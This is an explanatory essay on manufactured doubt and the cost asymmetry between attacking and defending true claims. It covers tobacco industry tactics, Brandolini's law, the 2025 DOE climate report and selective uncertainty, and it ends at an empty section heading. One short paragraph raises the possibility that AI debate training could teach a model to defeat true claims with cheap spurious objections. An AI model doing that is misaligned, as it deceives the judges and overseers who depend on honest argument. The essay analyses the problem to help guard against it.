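# How manufactured doubt exploits the cost asymmetry between attacking and defending true claims

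## What manufactured doubt is and how it began

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty about a well-supported claim, created on purpose by people who gain from it. They usually gain time. A company whose product causes disease can keep selling it for as long as regulators, courts and customers believe that scientists still disagree about whether it does. The best-known case is the American cigarette industry's campaign, begun in 1953, against the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Such campaigns work partly because of a cost asymmetry: an objection may take one sentence to raise and years of research to answer.

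Definitions of manufactured doubt vary slightly. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) defines it as the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts and evidence to promote an agenda, often for money. This definition emphasises distorted facts, but a campaign can also create doubt with statements that are individually true, so it helps to distinguish manufactured doubt from related concepts.

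### Scepticism, error and lying

Charles Cameron, medical director of the American Cancer Society in the 1950s, at first doubted the link between smoking and disease. By 1956 the evidence had persuaded him, and he argued for the link in public. Science depends on this kind of honest scepticism. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (Camargo, 2026) draws on the work of the legal scholars Thomas McGarity and Wendy Wagner to contrast ordinary criticism, which helps researchers converge on an answer, with manufactured challenges, which prolong the appearance of dissent.

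Manufactured doubt is created on purpose, unlike ordinary error. A scientist who misreads data, or a journalist who repeats a company's argument in good faith, may spread as much doubt as the company did. Goldberg and Vandenberg call those who create the doubt "manufacturers" and those who pass it on, knowingly or not, "perpetuators".

Lying is harder to separate from manufactured doubt, because the same people often do both. A liar asserts something he believes to be false, while someone who manufactures doubt need not assert anything about the claim itself. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute* quotes a 1972 memo in which Fred Panzer, a vice-president of that industry lobbying body, described the method as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". In the longer extract on SourceWatch, Panzer called this a "holding strategy" and wrote that the industry had followed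 it for nearly twenty years. The companies also lied, as a federal judge ruled in a 2006 racketeering judgment that the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. But a sentence such as "there is no proof" is hard to show is false, because its truth depends on what the speaker counts as proof.

Outsiders can rarely see the purpose behind an effort to raise doubt. Camargo argues that they can still establish it, given enough detail, and that companies' internal documents have settled the question in some cases. Without such documents, "manufactured doubt" is easy to use as an insult. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a paper in favour of screening women in their forties for breast cancer, treats the continued use of an unfavourable Canadian trial as manufactured doubt, based on what it presents as speculation about motive. Both sides in that dispute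 may believe what they write.

### Judge, burden of proof and standard of proof

Whether doubt changes a decision depends on the rules under which someone decides. Suppose a tenant moves out and the landlord keeps the deposit, alleging that the tenant burned the kitchen worktop. The two take the matter to an adjudicator. The adjudicator is the judge, meaning whoever decides between the parties. (A judge in this sense can equally be a court, an expert panel, a regulator, an editor, a reader or an AI model.)

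The burden of proof is the duty to prove a point, and the party who bears it loses if the point stays unproved. In a dispute over a tenant's deposit where nobody took photographs, the tenant gets the money back if the landlord bears the burden, but the landlord keeps it if the tenant does.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a point to count as proved. Say the landlord does have photographs showing a clean worktop when the tenant arrived and a burned one when the tenant left. The landlord probably wins if the adjudicator asks only what is more likely than not. But if the adjudicator requires certainty, the tenant can win just by suggesting that a visiting plumber might have put down a hot tool. Because the same evidence can succeed under one standard and fail under another, a party with weak evidence has good reason to argue about the burden and standard of proof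 instead.

### The cigarette companies' answer to the cancer studies

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study linking lung cancer to smoking. They had asked people who were already ill about their habits. Patients in such studies may misremember, and interviewers may hear what they expect to hear, so Doll and Hill hid each patient's diagnosis from the assistants who collected the data. They then began a second study, which recorded the smoking habits of some 40,000 British doctors and followed them to see who developed lung cancer. The historian Allan Brandt, testifying as an expert witness in the US Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, counted at least five such population studies published by late 1953. In December of that year Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that tobacco tar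 painted on the backs of mice produced tumours.

Brandt gave no single date for the scientific consensus but found abundant, replicated evidence for the claim by the mid-1950s. He was testifying for the government against the companies, so his dating deserves some caution, but two documents from 1953 support it. In February, Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature for his employer and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link. In September, Joseph Garland, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, called the association strong enough to be proof "within the everyday meaning of the word".

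On 14 December 1953, the heads of every major cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with John Hill of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The group had not met since 1939, and an antitrust conviction for price fixing had made the companies wary of appearing to work together. The executives wanted a committee to put out reassuring information. Hill thought a campaign that merely called the harms unproven would look self-interested, so he advised them to pay for research. The companies agreed and named the new body the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

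They announced it on 4 January 1954 in an advertisement that Hill & Knowlton executives had written and that ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes", and that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. It did not call the cancer studies wrong, and it promised money for research and an advisory board of independent scientists. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* describes an edited draft that suggests how carefully the statement was worded. The edit changed the description of the researchers who had found the link from "unquestioned professional standing" to "professional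 standing".

Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from offices one floor below its own in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The executive director came from the firm and had no scientific background. The first chairman was Timothy Hartnett, the retired president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The committee funded real science, but Brandt testified that most of it concerned the basic mechanisms of cancer rather than whether cigarettes caused it.

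What the companies wrote in private is much harder to defend than their January 1954 advertisement. A defender could argue, with some force, that some competent people still had doubts when the advertisement ran and that a responsible firm should pay for research. But in December 1953, before the committee had funded anything, Hartnett listed as one of the hurdles ahead how to handle "significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop". Someone with honest doubts would have wanted to know about such results, while Hartnett was planning how to manage them. The companies also kept their public position unchanged after 1956, when Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reported isolating cancer-causing compounds from the smoke of the company's Camel cigarettes and wrote that a method was needed for removing them.

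American sugar producers set up an industry research body in 1943, before the cigarette makers did. The tobacco committee later hired the sugar body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts.

### The 1969 memo

"Smoking and Health Proposal", a nine-page marketing paper from 1969, gave the practice its slogan, "Doubt is our product". It describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a way of "establishing a controversy".

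The archive record points to Brown & Williamson as the source of the memo, though some accounts credit R. J. Reynolds. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* places the document (pages 690010951 to 690010959) in the Brown & Williamson collection of *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents*, an online archive at the University of California, San Francisco. Trinity College also cites it from Brown & Williamson's records. The two companies later merged, which may explain the confusion. Nobody has firmly identified the individual author, but SourceWatch makes what it calls an educated guess that Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, wrote it with help from colleagues.

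The memo shows the company's method, but it is poor evidence of what its writers privately thought. People often quote the slogan as a confession that the company knew the truth and hid it. However, the writers went on to say that a controversy would give them an opening to put across "the real facts about smoking and health", and an adjacent document listing the proposal's objectives calls the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction". The writers may have believed this, or they may have been writing for bosses who liked to read it. Teague's and Rodgman's reports are much stronger evidence of private knowledge. The proposal also had a modest purpose, which was to add text about smoking and disease to cigarette advertisements. The company designed such advertisements for its Kool brand and tried them on focus groups.

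### What five campaigns had in common

Much of what the public knows about these papers comes from a few books. Robert Proctor, a historian of science, proposed the word "agnotology" for the study of how people make and maintain ignorance. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later headed the US workplace safety agency, took the memo's slogan for the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). Gilbert (2009), in a review of the book, summarised one of its complaints, that businesses press for research into every last uncertainty before anyone makes policy. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed a small group of scientists from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and then global warming. American Educator's *Mercenary Science* (2021) describes "product defense" firms that now sell manufactured doubt to other industries.

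Goldberg and Vandenberg wanted to know what such campaigns share. They compared five:

- the tobacco industry, on the harms of smoking and secondhand smoke;
- the coal industry, which resisted miners' claims for compensation for black lung disease;
- the sugar industry, which shifted the blame for heart and metabolic disease to dietary fat;
- Syngenta, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, which attacked a scientist who had found hormonal effects in aquatic animals;
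- the Marshall Institute, a think tank founded by Cold War physicists, together with associated scientists, on fossil fuels and global warming.

They drew on scholarly books, journal articles, investigative journalism and legal evidence, including the tobacco archive. They began with tobacco and listed each deceptive tactic they found, then went through the other four cases, adding tactics and widening definitions. The final list had 28 tactics. All five organisations had used five of them: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable people, misrepresenting data, using hyperbolic or absolutist language (such as "junk science"), and gaining influence over government and law. Another six appeared in four cases, six in three, eight in two and three in only one.

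This inventory is useful, but Goldberg and Vandenberg's data don't support their further claims that the five shared tactics are the most effective ones and the strongest sign that a doubt is manufactured. They took the cases from their own earlier review of manufactured doubt, *Distract, delay, disrupt*, and chose them partly because they were already well documented. Every case was therefore already known to involve manufactured doubt. To learn whether a tactic is a sign of manufactured doubt, one would also have to count how often it appears in honest disputes, and the comparison included none. Scientists routinely attack each other's study designs, and health charities recruit famous doctors and lobby governments. If honest parties use a tactic as often as dishonest ones do, its use is no evidence of motive. The claim about effectiveness has a similar gap, since the comparison included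 no campaigns chosen for having failed.

The cases are not fully independent either, as Hockett's move from sugar to tobacco illustrates. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically, that they had to infer intent from other writers' phrasing, and that a blank in their table may only mean that no document has surfaced. They also accept that some tactics have legitimate uses, and that suppressing information is a stronger sign of manufactured doubt than hosting a conference. That last point seems right, but it fits poorly with the special status they give to the five shared tactics.

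### Three ways of arguing

Many of the 28 tactics are ways of delivering a message, such as ghostwriting, public relations, conferences and lobbying. They need money, and a judge can sometimes counter them by asking who paid. The tactics that concern the argument itself are harder to counter because they can look exactly like good criticism. Most of them fall into three groups, and the Frank Statement uses all three within a few lines.

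Selective uncertainty means criticizing every weakness in the other side's evidence while exempting one's own from the same scrutiny. Attacks on study design and misrepresentation of data are examples. The sponsors told readers that numerous scientists questioned the cancer statistics, then declared, without offering any statistics, that they believed cigarettes were not injurious.

A demand for impossible proof raises the standard beyond what any obtainable evidence can meet. The phrase "no proof" had this effect in 1954. Two years later, Cameron asked what proof the critics wanted. If they wanted a controlled experiment that gave living people lung cancer, he hoped nobody would ever carry it out.

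Shifting the burden of proof makes the other side answer for something it did not need to prove, or replaces the question with a different one. Blaming other causes is the most common form on the list. The sponsors suggested that the figures might fit many other aspects of modern life, without having to name any. Researchers then had to rule those out.

The same question arises in AI debate, a method in which AI models argue opposing sides before a less capable judge, because training may reward one model for attacking a true claim. If objections are easy to raise and hard to answer, the attacking model might learn to win as the cigarette companies did.

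## Why attacking a true claim can cost less than defending it

In January 2013, after watching former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi argue with a journalist on television, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it. People now call this Brandolini's law. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat had already complained in 1845 that his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, and that he then needed long, dry dissertations to show what it left out.

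Brandolini's law, that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as creating it, is an adage. Itamar, in *Brandolini's Law*, calls it a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and offers a weaker version that holds more widely, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Measurements of the ratio are hard to find, and people usually cite anecdotes instead. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, checked a popular YouTube video about COVID-19 by a pineapple importer. He estimated that the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to check. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a ratio of 96 to 1, far above Brandolini's ten. But Yates's three days included interviewing experts and writing an article that people would want to read, and he presumably had to guess how long the importer had spent.

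Anecdotes like his come from a biased sample, too. Most nonsense is forgotten without anyone refuting it, and people remember the cases that spread far enough for someone to spend three days on them. The ratio for false statements in general could be much lower. Who wins a dispute also depends on how much time the defender has and how the judge treats the objections that the defender never reaches.

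### A model of the costs

Suppose an attacker raises *n* objections to a true claim. Each takes *r* units of effort to raise and *c* to answer, and the defender has *B* units available. All the objections are spurious, meaning that the attacker presents them as showing that the claim is wrong, but none does. Given enough time, the defender could rebut them all.

An attacker who raises *n* objections and spends *r* on each spends *n* × *r* in total. A defender who has a budget of *B* and spends *c* on each answer can answer *B* / *c* objections. If *n* is larger than that, *n* − *B* / *c* objections go unanswered.

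Suppose an attacker raises 20 objections, each of which takes five minutes to raise and an hour to answer, and the defender has ten hours. The attacker spends 100 minutes, and the defender spends all ten hours answering half of the objections. Eleven objections, or 55 minutes of work, would have been enough to leave one unanswered. If the defender then got another ten hours, the attacker could still leave one unanswered by spending another 50 minutes to raise ten more.

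If the judge treats an unanswered objection as conceded, and rejects the claim over a single conceded objection, the attacker wins this dispute despite the defender's ten good answers.

Now suppose the judge makes the attacker rest its case on its two best objections. The defender needs two hours to answer them and has eight left over. With a limit of *k* objections, the defender can answer everything as long as *k* × *c* is no more than *B*, so any limit up to ten would work here. The effort of raising an objection no longer affects the result, so even an attacker who could produce objections effortlessly would gain no advantage from producing more.

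Many judges would do something in between. They would not treat the ten leftover objections as conceded, but they might give each a small chance of being right. If that chance is 5 per cent and the judge treats the objections as independent, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. So a judge who finds each objection feeble can still seriously doubt the claim. But this judge has made a mistake, because the failure of the attacker's first ten objections is a reason to think less of the other ten. That reason is stronger if the judge chose which ten to test, since a defender would naturally start with the easy ones.

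Both remedies have drawbacks. If only one of 20 objections is sound and the judge tests 10 at random, the judge will miss it half the time. A two-objection limit could hurt an honest critic who has many modest criticisms that add up, or who can't tell in advance which objection is fatal. The model assumes that the claim is true, but the judge has to choose a rule without knowing whether it is.

### Floods of weak objections

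In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the name "Gish gallop" for raising so many weak arguments, so quickly, that an opponent has no time to answer them all. She named it after Duane Gish, a creationist whom she described as its "most avid practitioner". The tactic works well in a stage debate because the defender has only a few minutes to reply, and the audience can see which points the defender skipped but usually can't tell whether those points were any good.

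American policy debate, a contest between school or university teams, rewards the same thing, because judges conventionally treat an unanswered, or "dropped", argument as conceded. This convention stops judges from deciding the round on their own opinions of the topic and makes each team engage with the other's arguments. It also gives teams a reason to raise more arguments than their opponents can answer, and many debaters have learned to talk extremely fast to do so. This is fair enough between two trained teams with equal time, since both can do it, but it becomes unfair when one side's points take an hour to establish and the other's take five minutes.

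A defender facing many objections can save work by grouping those that share a mistake and answering them together. Itamar advises answering only the key points, but that works only if the judge weighs the objections rather than counting how many went unanswered.

### Why objections are cheap

The model so far rests on the assumption that answering an objection takes more work than raising one. One reason is that a well-supported claim rests on many pieces of evidence, and an attacker needs only one apparent gap. By the mid-1950s, the case against cigarettes rested on interviews with patients, studies that followed whole populations, and experiments on mice. Each line of evidence had its own possible flaws, and an attacker could pick any of them. Several independent lines of evidence make a claim more secure, because the others still support it if one fails. But every new study also gives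 an attacker something else to object to, and someone who thinks each line of evidence depends on the others will treat a flaw in one as fatal to the claim.

The attacker also does not have to offer another explanation. If the cigarette companies had blamed lung cancer on a particular feature of modern life, such as road tar, researchers could have tested this by comparing road workers with everyone else, and the companies would have had a claim of their own to defend. An attacker who offers no explanation can also raise objections that contradict each other.

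Checking an objection often takes expertise that raising it does not. For example, anyone can follow the argument that carbon dioxide can't warm a planet because the air on Mars is almost all carbon dioxide and Mars is freezing. Pointing out that Mars has very thin air isn't enough to answer it, because there is still more than twenty times as much carbon dioxide above each square metre of Mars as above each square metre of Earth. A proper answer has to explain that the gas absorbs heat over a narrower range of wavelengths at low pressure, that Mars has hardly any water vapour to add to the effect, and that Mars gets less than half as much sunlight as Earth. Many people who know the argument is wrong could not give that answer.

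A defender has to get such details right, which adds to the work. A careless answer takes as little effort as a careless objection, but a mistake in the answer gives the attacker another objection.

An unresolved dispute helps whichever side gains from delay. Cigarette companies gained because their product stayed on sale in the meantime. But if a regulation is already in force and stays in force until someone disproves the science behind it, delay favours those defending the claim.

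### When attacking costs more

The asymmetry can also run the other way. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implied that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. It stood for nearly two centuries, until Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a counterexample in 1966:

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

Finding the counterexample took a computer, but anyone can check it with a pencil in a few minutes, and no amount of effort could defend the conjecture after that. Early work on AI debate relied on the hope that in most disputes, as in this one, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

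The claim here was easy to refute because it was false, it covered every case without exception, and the judge could verify the counterexample without trusting anyone. Most claims that companies attack are different. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is about how much smoking raises the risk, so a woman who smokes all her life and dies at 95 in a car accident is not a counterexample. But she looks like one to a judge who thinks the claim means that every smoker gets cancer.

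False claims that take a lot of work to construct can also be easy to refute. Mathematicians often find the mistake in an amateur's proof of a famous conjecture much faster than the amateur wrote it. The food researcher Brian Wansink spent decades publishing striking results about eating habits, and critics found elementary statistical errors in his papers in far less time. But it took them longer to get people in authority to act, and people who have never heard of him probably still believe some of his conclusions. The work needed to refute a claim therefore depends on whether refuting it means showing an expert that it is wrong, which may take an afternoon, or getting everyone who believed it to stop, which may be impossible.

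Answers can also be reused. Once somebody has written a good reply about Mars, others can link to it. A repeated objection therefore takes much less work to answer than a new one, at least when the judge is willing to read the old reply.

### The 2025 climate report

A 2025 report from the US Department of Energy is an unusually well-documented case for testing the model. The claim under attack was that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Environmental Protection Agency had reached that conclusion in 2009, in a decision known as the endangerment finding, and American limits on greenhouse gas emissions depended on it. The Trump administration wanted to repeal the finding. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, recruited four scientists and an economist who were well known for doubting mainstream views on climate change: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick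 and Roy Spencer.

Their report came out on 29 July. According to the summary on the Department of Energy's *Climate* page, they concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive efforts to cut emissions could do more harm than good. The department gave the public 30 days to comment.

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University used those 30 days to organise a reply. Their reply, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025), had more than 85 contributors, according to its summary.

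Sources disagree about how long the original report took. Curry (2025) wrote that the group assembled in April, and The Japan Times (2025) said the work took four months. E&E News' *DOE reframes climate consensus as a debate* reported that the five produced 141 pages less than two months after joining the department. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, counted 439 pages in the reply, while Pielke, in *Science is Not Team Sport*, counted 459.

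| | Department's report | Reply | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | more than 85 | 17 |
| Calendar time | 2 to 4 months | 1 month | below 1 |
| Author-months (authors × months) | 10 to 20 | 85 | 4 to 9 |
| Pages | about 141 | 439 to 459 | about 3 |

Some of the scientists saw Brandolini's law in these figures. Gavin (2025), in *Climate Scientists response to DOE report*, cited the number of authors as a clear example but gave the ratio as 13, when 85 to 5 is 17. A reader commenting on Curry's post quoted the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather making the same point about length. The defenders did use more people and pages, as the law would suggest. But none of the rows measures work, and the ratio ranges from below 1 to 17 depending on what one counts.

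Author-months come closest to measuring each side's work, but they are a poor measure because they show how long people had, which may be very different from how long they spent. Neither side appears to have published its hours. If the five authors worked full-time for two months, they spent about 210 working days on the attack. If each of the 85 contributors also spent two days on a section in their own specialty, they spent 170 days in total, and the defence took less time than the attack.

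Page counts are a worse measure of effort. Curry described the reply as lightly edited and loosely coordinated, and such a compilation is longer than a document that someone has had time to cut. By her account, its 20 pages on solar variability were essentially comments that scientists had also submitted to the news site Carbon Brief, so including them took very little work. The report had some padding too. In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, McKitrick (2026) recalled inserting 12 pages of extracts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Page counts also leave out earlier work. Dessler and Kopp calculated that nearly 11 per cent of the report's citations were to its own authors, against an average of 2.4 per cent in the IPCC's latest volume on physical science. The five were partly restating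 arguments they had spent years developing, and the people who replied also had decades of research to draw on.

The reply was only part of the defence. Carbon Brief worked with dozens of scientists on a separate factcheck, which found at least 100 false or misleading statements. The National Academies also reviewed the 2009 finding and concluded that the evidence for it is now even stronger.

Single points show the asymmetry better than the totals do. In one sentence on sea level, the five authors wrote that American tide gauges in aggregate show "no obvious acceleration" beyond the historical average. Dessler and Kopp objected that the authors had given no statistical analysis to support this. The reviewers' answer ran to 20 pages, by Curry's count, and found acceleration both at many individual gauges and in the combined record for the contiguous United States. Curry responded in a few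 lines, citing a new paper that had found no statistically significant acceleration at about 95 per cent of the locations it tested worldwide. Answering her requires explaining that a single gauge is noisy, so most gauges can fail a significance test even when the combined record passes one.

The report also shows that an attacker does not need a consistent account. It describes a recent fall in how much sunlight the Earth reflects. One possible cause is a change in clouds that would make the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide than many scientists think. But as Dessler and Kopp pointed out, the report argues elsewhere that climate models are too sensitive, and does not mention this possibility.

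### The authors' defence

The five authors deny that they were attacking climate science. McKitrick wrote that they relied on mainstream peer-reviewed work, quoted the IPCC extensively and wanted to broaden the discussion by covering evidence that others had played down. He said they had demanded and received complete editorial independence. Koonin told The Japan Times that the reply looked like exactly the discussion he had hoped for. Curry called it a "laudable effort" but said it gave her no reason to change any of the report's conclusions. She noted, with some glee, that people who had complained about the report's hasty preparation had written three times as many pages in a month.

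Some of this defence is persuasive. The effort that went into the reply can't show that the report was manufactured doubt, because a correct and important criticism might have provoked just as large a response. Dessler and Kopp compare the report's methods with the tobacco industry's, but they acknowledge that its authors had already published some of these ideas in peer-reviewed journals, which suggests that the authors believed them. Curry also responded, drafting a new paragraph on tornadoes and a new subsection on hurricane losses, and cutting several sentences on the sun.

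Her joke about haste is weaker. The reviewers were quick because they had recruited 85 people, and they did not claim to have finished. Dessler and Kopp wrote that they had undoubtedly missed numerous errors and made some themselves. In extracts that Curry reprinted, Pielke listed several statements in the reply that he considered false, including one about the number of scenarios in an older IPCC set. In the model's terms, the reviewers had more objections to answer than their budget allowed, and the department had set that budget. The public had 12 weeks to comment on a draft of the most recent National Climate Assessment, the government's regular report on climate change.

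Once the reviewers had submitted their comments, the five authors became the ones with a claim to defend, against more than 400 pages of objections and over 2,300 public comments, many of them worthless by Curry's account. But nobody required them to answer, and the Department of Energy (2025) had announced that it would not reply to comments individually. Curry dealt with the 24 pages on climate sensitivity in a short paragraph that began by calling them "stuff that isn't useful". She described this as an initial assessment and promised a closer reading. A lawsuit over how the department had set up the panel has since prevented the five from responding as a group, but McKitrick says that they have been working through the criticisms individually. A judge decided the case against the department in January 2026, according to RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain* (2026).

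The exchange doesn't seem to have decided the outcome for the endangerment finding. The Environmental Protection Agency rescinded it, saying that the law gave the agency no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, and McKitrick points to a footnote in which the agency said it had not relied on the report. The dispute over the science has continued. In November 2026, Dessler wrote in *The Fix Is Still In* (2026) that one of the five had told him about a revised version, so the reviewers may soon have to answer a second report.

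## Selective uncertainty

In 2017 DrinkWise, an organisation funded by the Australian alcohol industry, issued posters with the line "It's not known if alcohol is safe to drink when you are pregnant". *Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* recounts that critics called this misleading. Doctors know that heavy drinking can harm the baby, but nobody has established the smallest amount that does. Health authorities usually conclude from this uncertainty that the safest course is not to drink at all, whereas DrinkWise used it to raise doubt about whether drinking is harmful.

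An attacker who uses selective uncertainty presents a real uncertainty as doubt about the main claim. The attacker also judges each unwelcome study in isolation and leaves out the places where independent lines of evidence agree. The tactic is hard to answer because the defender can't truthfully deny the uncertainty, and admitting it looks like conceding the main claim.

### From a real gap to a doubtful claim

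When Ireland planned to put cancer warnings on alcohol, the trade group Spirits Canada objected that alcohol "may contribute to, but cannot be said to cause cancers". For an individual drinker this is nearly right, since a doctor usually can't tell whether a particular tumour would have appeared without alcohol. But the warning was about whether drinking raises the risk across a population, a different question with much better evidence. Fourteen of the 16 industry submissions examined in *Labelling the debate* attacked the scientific basis of the labels.

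The British Soft Drinks Association has answered most new research on sugary drinks by criticising the study's design, according to *How does the British Soft Drink Association respond to media research reporting*. In 2015 a review in the *British Medical Journal* pooled earlier studies and found that people who habitually had sugary drinks developed type 2 diabetes more often, even after allowing for body fat. The researchers properly acknowledged that they could not draw definitive conclusions about cause and effect. The association's director general cited this admission to dismiss the whole review as "a health campaign statement masquerading as an academic study".

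Goldberg and Vandenberg studied five campaigns and found unreasonable arguments that correlation is not causation only in the tobacco campaign. The soft drink and alcohol examples suggest that the argument is more common. Experts in "product defense" often don't deny that an exposure causes disease. According to Project Syndicate, they dissect each study for flaws and then call the evidence inconclusive.

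Such criticism leaves out how the studies support each other. For example, even if lung cancer patients misremembered how much they had smoked, that would not explain why tobacco tar gave mice tumours.

### The arithmetic of judging studies one at a time

Suppose five independent studies test a claim, and each result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The judge starts at even odds and multiplies them by three for each study, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

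| Studies judged together | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |

If the standard of proof is 95 per cent, no single study meets it, but any three together would. A judge who takes the studies one by one and discards each that falls short will have no evidence left and will still put the probability at 50 per cent. Courts have disagreed about whether an expert may combine studies that individually fall short.

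A claim can also survive a good deal of fair criticism when the judge assesses all the evidence together. Suppose the attacker persuades the judge that every study has weaknesses and deserves a factor of two instead of three. The odds fall to 32 to 1, still a probability of 97 per cent. If each study deserves only 1.5, the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent, and the claim no longer meets the standard. Criticism of individual studies can therefore legitimately defeat a claim, but because every study has weaknesses, the judge has to consider how much each one matters.

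### When the studies share a flaw

The calculation depends heavily on the word "independent". If all five studies have the same flaw, they may agree because of the flaw.

Suppose each study had a 90 per cent chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, which gives the factor of three. Suppose also that there is some chance that a shared flaw would have made all five positive whether or not the claim is true. The last column shows the effect of adding two studies, each with the same factor of three, whose method cannot have the flaw.

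| Chance of a shared flaw | Probability of the claim after five studies | After two more studies without the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 92.1% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 86.1% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 76.9% | 96.8% |

Even a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw lowers confidence in the claim below the 95 per cent standard. If the claim were false and the studies sound, the chance of five positive results would be about 1 in 400, so a shared flaw, with a chance of 1 in 20, is a much more plausible reason for them all to be wrong. Once the judge suspects such a flaw, a sixth study of the same kind adds little confidence, but two of a different kind restore most of it.

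This honest version of the objection is a good one. Unlike in the usual attack, the critic has to name a flaw that could affect all the studies, and other researchers can then design a study that avoids it. An attacker who finds a different fault in each of five studies hasn't made this argument, because five unrelated faults probably wouldn't explain why all five studies reached the same answer.

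Alcohol and breast cancer may be a real example. *How Much Alcohol Is Too Much?* (Saini) described a combined analysis of 37 studies and 2.5 million women in which the risk rose with the amount of alcohol, even at low intakes. Women who drink may differ from women who don't in other ways that affect breast cancer, and this could bias all 37 studies. *Does alcohol really cause breast cancer?* (Bowthorpe, December 2025) reported on a genetic study of more than 1.4 million people that found no link. Genetic studies generally compare people whose genes incline them to drink more or less, which avoids much of the problem, but they can miss a modest effect if the genes change drinking only slightly.

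The genetic result is a fair reason to be somewhat less sure that alcohol causes breast cancer. Presenting it as doubt about whether alcohol causes cancer at all would be selective, because the same researchers found moderate evidence that alcohol contributes to cancers of the head and neck, oesophagus and bowel.

### Circulating only the unfavourable results

An attacker can also mislead a judge without criticising any study or publishing anything false. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this with simulated scientists who compare two treatments. They know that the first works half the time. The second is slightly better, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random opinion, and those who favour the second treatment test it, share the results with colleagues and update their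 beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The model also contains policy makers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment, run no tests and hear from only some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends them only those that go against the treatment. In many versions of the model, the scientists become more than 99 per cent sure of the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite.

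The propagandist relies on chance. Suppose the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time. About 37 per cent of ten-person studies will then show five successes or fewer, which makes the treatment look no better than the old one. With 100 people in each study, under 3 per cent will show 50 or fewer. So if researchers divide 200 patients among 20 small studies, a propagandist can expect about seven disappointing results to quote. If they put the same patients into two large studies, there will probably be none. (Weatherall and colleagues count only results below half, which reduces the percentages to about 17 and 2.)

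Suppose policy makers think the new treatment works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the true rate is 60. Each success they hear about multiplies the odds that the rate is 60 per cent by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. Twenty scientists treat ten patients each, and the average study has two more successes than failures. A policy maker who listens to four of the scientists hears of eight extra successes on average. The propagandist forwards every study in which failures outnumber successes, which on average means about three studies with 9.4 extra failures between them. Because 9.4 is more than eight, these real results move the policy maker away from the truth on average.

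Someone who listened to five scientists would hear of ten extra successes and move slowly towards the truth. Larger studies help much more. If each scientist treated 100 patients, someone who listened to just one would hear of 20 extra successes on average, and the propagandist could find fewer than two extra failures in the results of all 20 scientists.

In the simulations, too, policy makers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when the studies were large. Having more scientists in the field did not reliably help, because a policy maker with time to hear only a few got no more good evidence, while the propagandist had more stray results to choose from. Long scientific debates also helped a propagandist who was already winning.

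Weatherall and colleagues then let the propagandist pay for research and publish only the unfavourable results. The best strategy was to run the smallest studies possible. With money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run a separate study on each and report only the failures, though real readers would presumably notice such small studies. Forwarding other people's results often worked better and cost far less. The cost asymmetry is extreme in this case because the scientists pay for the evidence that the attacker uses against them.

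In another version, policy makers heard only from a journalist who always reported one result for each side. They still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. Balanced reporting never made them more accurate than random reporting did.

### Biased researchers and biased funding

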